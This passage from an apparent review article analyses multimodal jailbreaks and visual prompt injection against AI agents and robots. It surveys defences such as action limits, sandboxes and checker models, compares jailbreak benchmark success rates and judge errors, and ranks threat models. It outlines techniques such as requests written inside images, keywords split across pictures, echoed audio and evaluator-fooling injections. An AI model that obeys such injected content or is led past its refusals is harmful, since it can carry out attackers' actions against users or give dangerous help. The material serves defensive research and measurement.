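Adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily solve this. Aichberger and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers attacked a self-driving car's camera and another sensor together.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Defences that look for the attack have to cope with faint pixels, plain text, distorted text and whatever comes next. NVIDIA, for example, has shown that rebus puzzles and rows of emoji-like symbols can carry an injection, and recommends moving protection from the input to the output. An operator can go further and restrict the actions themselves. Let A be the set of permitted actions and h(a) the harm that an action a can do. If separate software carries out the model's command only when it belongs to A, then for every possible input

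harm of one step ≤ the largest h(a) for a in A

The input doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for a patch, a pop-up or an attack that nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker can't change the software that enforces the limit. Harm can still add up over many steps, so an operator also needs limits on totals, such as a spending cap for the whole task.

Cao and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox, away from the user's real files, and using permission checks to block deletion or require the user to confirm it. They also suggest that an operating system could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent's. Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid computer-use agents for now, or to run them in a virtual machine that contains no sensitive data.

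The right limits depend on the task. An agent that summarises emails doesn't need to send any, and without that ability it can't leak a file by email, even if an injection succeeds. An agent that answers emails does need to send them. The operator can let it reply only to people who have written and deny it access to other files, but the attacker may be one of those people. Limits also do little to prevent harm within the task. If the user asks for the best camera under £300, an altered photo could make the agent buy the seller's worse one without exceeding its permissions or budget.

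A confirmation step covers some of these cases, but people who have to approve every click may stop reading what they approve. Developers can instead have another model check each action. Wu and colleagues tested an evaluator that reviewed the agent's work and could ask for a second try. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an accurate caption of the altered picture. The rate rose to 36% when the attacker fooled the evaluator as well, because the evaluator sometimes rejected correct work and recommended what the attacker wanted.

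Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so that no pixels can reach it. It could easily flag an agent that should be summarising posts but tries to open a terminal. A click at a given point on the screen would be harder to check, because the checker's input doesn't show which button is there. Agents that call named functions, such as one for adding an item to a basket, are easier to check than agents that only move a mouse.

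For a robot, the equivalent is a separate controller that limits speed, force and the area in which it may move, whatever the model commands. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a 10-kilogram robot carries 20 joules at two metres per second but only 1.25 at half a metre per second. At the lower speed it may still cause damage, but it is much less likely to injure someone. The limit should rely on measurements that an attacker can't influence through the scene, such as the robot's own wheel speed. A rule that allows full speed whenever the camera shows nobody nearby would fail if an attacker fooled the camera. Designers also need to decide what happens when the controller blocks a command. Stopping is usually safe for a slow warehouse robot, but not for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway.

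## What success rates measure and which attacks matter for serious misuse

FigStep writes a forbidden request as a list title inside a picture. Five research teams have tried it on versions of LLaVA. It usually worked in tests by Gong and colleagues, who invented it, and by Zong and colleagues. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) reported a lower success rate. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) and *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that it rarely worked.

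| Team | Model | What counted as success | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | The model answered the request | 90.4 |
| Gong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | People judged at least one of five answers forbidden | 84.0 |
| Das and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 7B | At least one of two judge models scored the answer 4 or 5 out of 5 | 62.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | The answer was harmful, fitted the request and gave detail | 15.5 |
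| Luo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | A guard model called the answer harmful | 8.4 |

The attack and the model are nearly the same in every row, but the teams used different requests and different rules for attempts and for success. The rates therefore depend as much on the tests as on LLaVA.

### From harmful answers to a measured rate

Some test sets contain questions that a model should answer. *MM-SafetyBench*, which Das and colleagues used, includes requests for legal and financial advice. In ATLAS, a 2025 jailbreak contest described in *Pushing the Limits of Safety*, one team noticed that a few of the supposedly harmful requests were benign, and rewrote some requests to sound more harmful. A model may also answer some requests without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 30% of Cui and colleagues' milder requests, so a 30% success rate on that set would mean the attack had achieved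 nothing. Allowing more attempts also raises the success rate.

The judge adds errors of its own. Let h be the share of answers that are truly harmful, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = h · s + (1 − h) · f

Suppose that 5% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

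A researcher who knows s and f can work backwards:

h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. But the result depends heavily on f. If the judge actually flags 12% of harmless answers, the same measured rate implies that only 2.6% of all answers are harmful. Comparing two attacks doesn't necessarily cancel the judge's error either, because a model that misreads a picture may give vague answers that the judge misclassifies more often than clear refusals.

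Das and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect a measured success rate. They tested an attack that starts with a harmless question about a picture and leads up to the forbidden request over three turns. They used the higher of two judges' scores, which catches more harmful answers but also includes both judges' false alarms. If each judge independently flagged 10% of harmless answers by mistake, the pair would flag 19%. With GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded for 77.3% of requests. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the small model Mistral-7B and rejudged the same answers, the rate fell to 67.5%. For the attack on LLaVA-1.6 7B, the switch made almost no difference.

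They also checked 65 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and counted 45 successes, while the original judges counted 48. The totals are close, but mistakes in both directions can cancel out.

An answer can be correctly judged harmful and still be useless to an attacker. Jia and colleagues score how severe the harm would be (1 to 10), how well the answer fits the request (1 to 5) and how much detail it gives (1 to 5). An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. GPT-5's responses to FigStep averaged 3.70 for detail, compared with 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests with GPT-5 and 15.8% with Gemini. If only detail had been scored, GPT-5 would have looked more vulnerable than Gemini, presumably because it was giving long, harmless answers.

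An attacker can also easily inflate the detail in an answer by asking for a longer one. The team that won ATLAS found that this raised its successes on Qwen2-VL-7B from 125 to 139 out of 150. The longer answers may have been more useful, or may only have looked more complete to the language model that judged them.

### What four benchmarks hold constant

Benchmarks make results more comparable by fixing some of these choices for everyone.

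| Benchmark | What it holds constant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K | The text jailbreak, while the attached picture changes | Whether text attacks are really stronger than picture attacks |
| MMJ-Bench | Six models, for six attacks and four defences | Results beyond eight kinds of risk and one type of prompt |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | The requests and the three-part score, for 13 attacks and 15 defences | How often the typed request would have worked |
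| ATLAS | The models, the judge and the original requests, for all teams | How much of each success came from the wording |

JailBreakV-28K, by Luo and colleagues, pairs each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with four kinds of picture (blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated illustration) and adds 8,000 picture attacks, for 28,000 test cases in total. On ten open models, the text jailbreaks succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, while no picture attack exceeded 30% on any model. This comparison is unfair to the picture attacks because the researchers chose the text jailbreaks from 89,940 candidates, keeping those that had already worked on the most language models, but did not select the picture attacks this way. The comparison between the four kinds of picture is sounder, and it shows that the choice of picture made little difference to how often the text jailbreaks succeeded.

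OmniSafeBench-MM, from December 2025, covers 50 risk categories and includes newer models. It tests 18 models according to its abstract, but its main comparison includes ten. One attack, which encodes the request in the picture and has the model decode it, succeeded 50.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.3% on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

The ATLAS competition used two phases to guard against attacks that fit only one test. In the first phase, 86 teams attacked two open models with 180 known requests. The best 20 teams then faced 150 new requests and an additional model whose weights they couldn't see. The first-phase leader's score fell from 96.95 to 66.22, while another team rose from 66.67 to 93.56 and won. The winners had redesigned their attack between the phases, moving some of the manipulative wording from the picture to the typed prompt because the models understood typed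 text better.

### The same request as plain text

The most important control for these results is the same request sent as plain text, with the same judge and number of attempts. Without it, a 40% success rate could mean either that the image bypassed the model's safety training or that the model would have answered without the image.

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to running this control on a large scale. They combined 272 harmful requests with six manipulative framings, such as a story or an academic analysis, and five kinds of relevant picture. They sent each combination to 16 models twice, once with the instructions typed and once with them written in an image. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, and instructions in an image succeeded 40.6% of the time. Excluding cases where the model misunderstood the request narrowed the gap only slightly,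 to 50.9% against 42.3%.

However, the typed version still came with a picture and a manipulative framing. In a separate test without a picture, the success rate was 34.8%. Blank, noisy or irrelevant pictures raised it by at most 2.2 percentage points, and relevant ones by 8 to 13. Pictures of authorisation documents had the largest effect. This suggests that the content of a picture can weaken refusals. A typed claim to hold the same authorisation might work just as well, but the test did not include that comparison.

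*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different conclusion. The researchers, who work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Typed requests almost never succeeded. When the researchers split the key words among several small pictures, up to 89% of requests succeeded on Llama 4 models, while the highest rates on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were 17% to 24%. With GPT-4o's audio model, 25% of requests succeeded when spoken in plain synthetic speech, and adding an echo raised that to 74%.

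The comparison between plain speech and speech with an echo is fair because both were tested on the same model. The comparison between 0% for text and 74% for audio is weaker because the two figures come from different versions of GPT-4o. The paper also makes claims about how well Gemini resists image attacks, although it tested Gemini only with audio. GPT-4.1 was used to judge only whether an answer was inappropriate, so some answers counted as successes may contain only textbook chemistry.

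Both sets of results can be right because the studies used different baselines. Kumar and colleagues compared altered inputs with typed requests that models nearly always refused. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of delivering requests whose wording had already weakened refusals. Suppose a model complies with 1% of plain typed requests, 40% of requests in pictures and 45% of typed requests inside a good story. The pictures clearly get past the model's refusals, but an attacker who knows the story gains nothing by using them. To estimate how much danger such attacks add, researchers need to compare them with the best text jailbreak as well as with plain typed requests.

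### Does a multimodal jailbreak make serious misuse more likely?

Serious misuse here means help with large-scale harm, such as a weapon that could kill many people or an attack on a hospital's computers. The argument that multimodal jailbreaks make it more likely has four premises:

1. The model can give help that the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere.
2. The developer has guarded text better than images or sound.
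3. The answer stays accurate when the attack works.
4. The attacker has the access that the attack requires.

All four have to hold for the same model and the same request.

The first premise is least likely to hold for the models that are easiest to jailbreak. In MMJailBench, GLM-4.1V-9B, a small open model, complied with 79.6% of requests in the category that covers violence, weapons and self-harm, while GPT-5 complied with 0.07%, or about two of 2,880. (GPT-5 also judged the responses, including its own.) A small model's compliance is weak evidence that it has any dangerous knowledge. The premise is more plausible for the largest models, and becomes more plausible as they improve.

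Protection also varies by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 2.1% of requests about violence and weapons but 15.1% of those about cyber abuse, while Gemini 3 Flash complied with 11.9% and 39.6%. These averages include ineffective framings that an attacker would soon abandon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates of the best and worst framings differed by 32.1 percentage points, so the best must have succeeded at least 32.1% of the time, compared with an overall average of 9.0%.

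The same data cast doubt on the second premise, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moving the instructions from text to an image, or the reverse, changed the attack success rate by 0.8 percentage points, and the choice of picture changed it by 2.0. An attacker targeting this model would do far better to work on the wording. The results for GPT-5 are less clear. Its rates for the two formats differed by 3.6 points around an average of about 2%, so nearly all of the few successful attacks used one format, but Wang and colleagues' summary doesn't show which.

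Kumar and colleagues' audio results support the premise more strongly, though only for models that developers have since replaced. Filters that check the model's answer should narrow the gap, whatever form the request took. A developer could settle the question for its own model by reporting in the system card how many attempts it made and how often the model refused the same requests when typed, photographed and spoken.

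None of these benchmarks tests the third premise directly. Their judges rate harm, relevance or detail, so a confident set of instructions can score highly and still be wrong. Errors add up in long procedures. A model that has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 necessary steps right will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Images add further errors, since the models in MMJailBench misunderstood 4.1% of requests written in images but only 0.4% of typed ones.

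How much inaccurate answers hinder misuse depends on the task. A beginner following a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell which step is wrong, and testing it could be slow, expensive or dangerous. Someone who wants malicious code can run it, read the error message and ask for a correction. The need for accurate answers is therefore a weaker barrier to cyberattacks than to biological or chemical weapons, and models' safeguards also worked less well against cyber requests.

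The fourth premise easily holds for handmade pictures and edited recordings, which need only an account and ordinary software. It mostly fails for computed images. Anyone who has the weights needed to compute one precisely can also retrain the model to stop refusing. An attacker without the weights has to compute the image on another model and rely on it transferring, which gained little or nothing against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Cui and colleagues' tests. One of the leading ATLAS teams built its second-phase attack from templates because gradient-based attacks transfer poorly.

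The evidence supports a narrow version of the argument. A handmade picture or altered recording could increase the danger if a capable model's developer has neglected that kind of input, particularly for tasks whose results the attacker can check. On the best-protected closed models that Wang and colleagues tested, the wording of a request mattered much more than whether it was sent as text or as an image.

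### Threat models in order of concern

Many harmful uses of images and sound don't involve getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. The attacks below are ranked by both how practical they already are and how much the image or sound contributes.

| Attacker | Access needed | What the image or sound adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster imitating a relative or a manager | Voice-cloning software and a short recording | The deception itself |
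| Abuser making sexual images of a real person | An image generator and a photograph | The harm itself |
| Third party hijacking someone's agent | A place in something the agent will view | A way past filters that check only text |
| Stranger misleading a robot | A surface within the camera's view | Often the only way in |
| User seeking dangerous help from a closed model with a handmade picture or edited speech | An ordinary account | A lot on some models, nothing on others |
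| The same user with a computed image | An open surrogate model and an account | Very little on the strongest models so far |
| User running an open model at home | The model's weights | Almost nothing, since retraining can remove the refusals |

Ranking by the worst possible outcome would move the fifth row to the top, because one accurate answer about a weapon could do more damage than thousands of frauds. That outcome also has the weakest evidence, because it requires all four premises to hold at once.

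Voice fraud doesn't require a jailbreak or an adversarial attack. Suppose a criminal clones a young woman's voice from a video she posted, then phones her parents in that voice, claiming to have been in an accident and asking for money. Any chatbot would write those words, so better refusal training wouldn't prevent the call. The voice-cloning company could check that the speaker has consented, the bank could delay an unusual transfer, and the parents could hang up and call their daughter on her own number.
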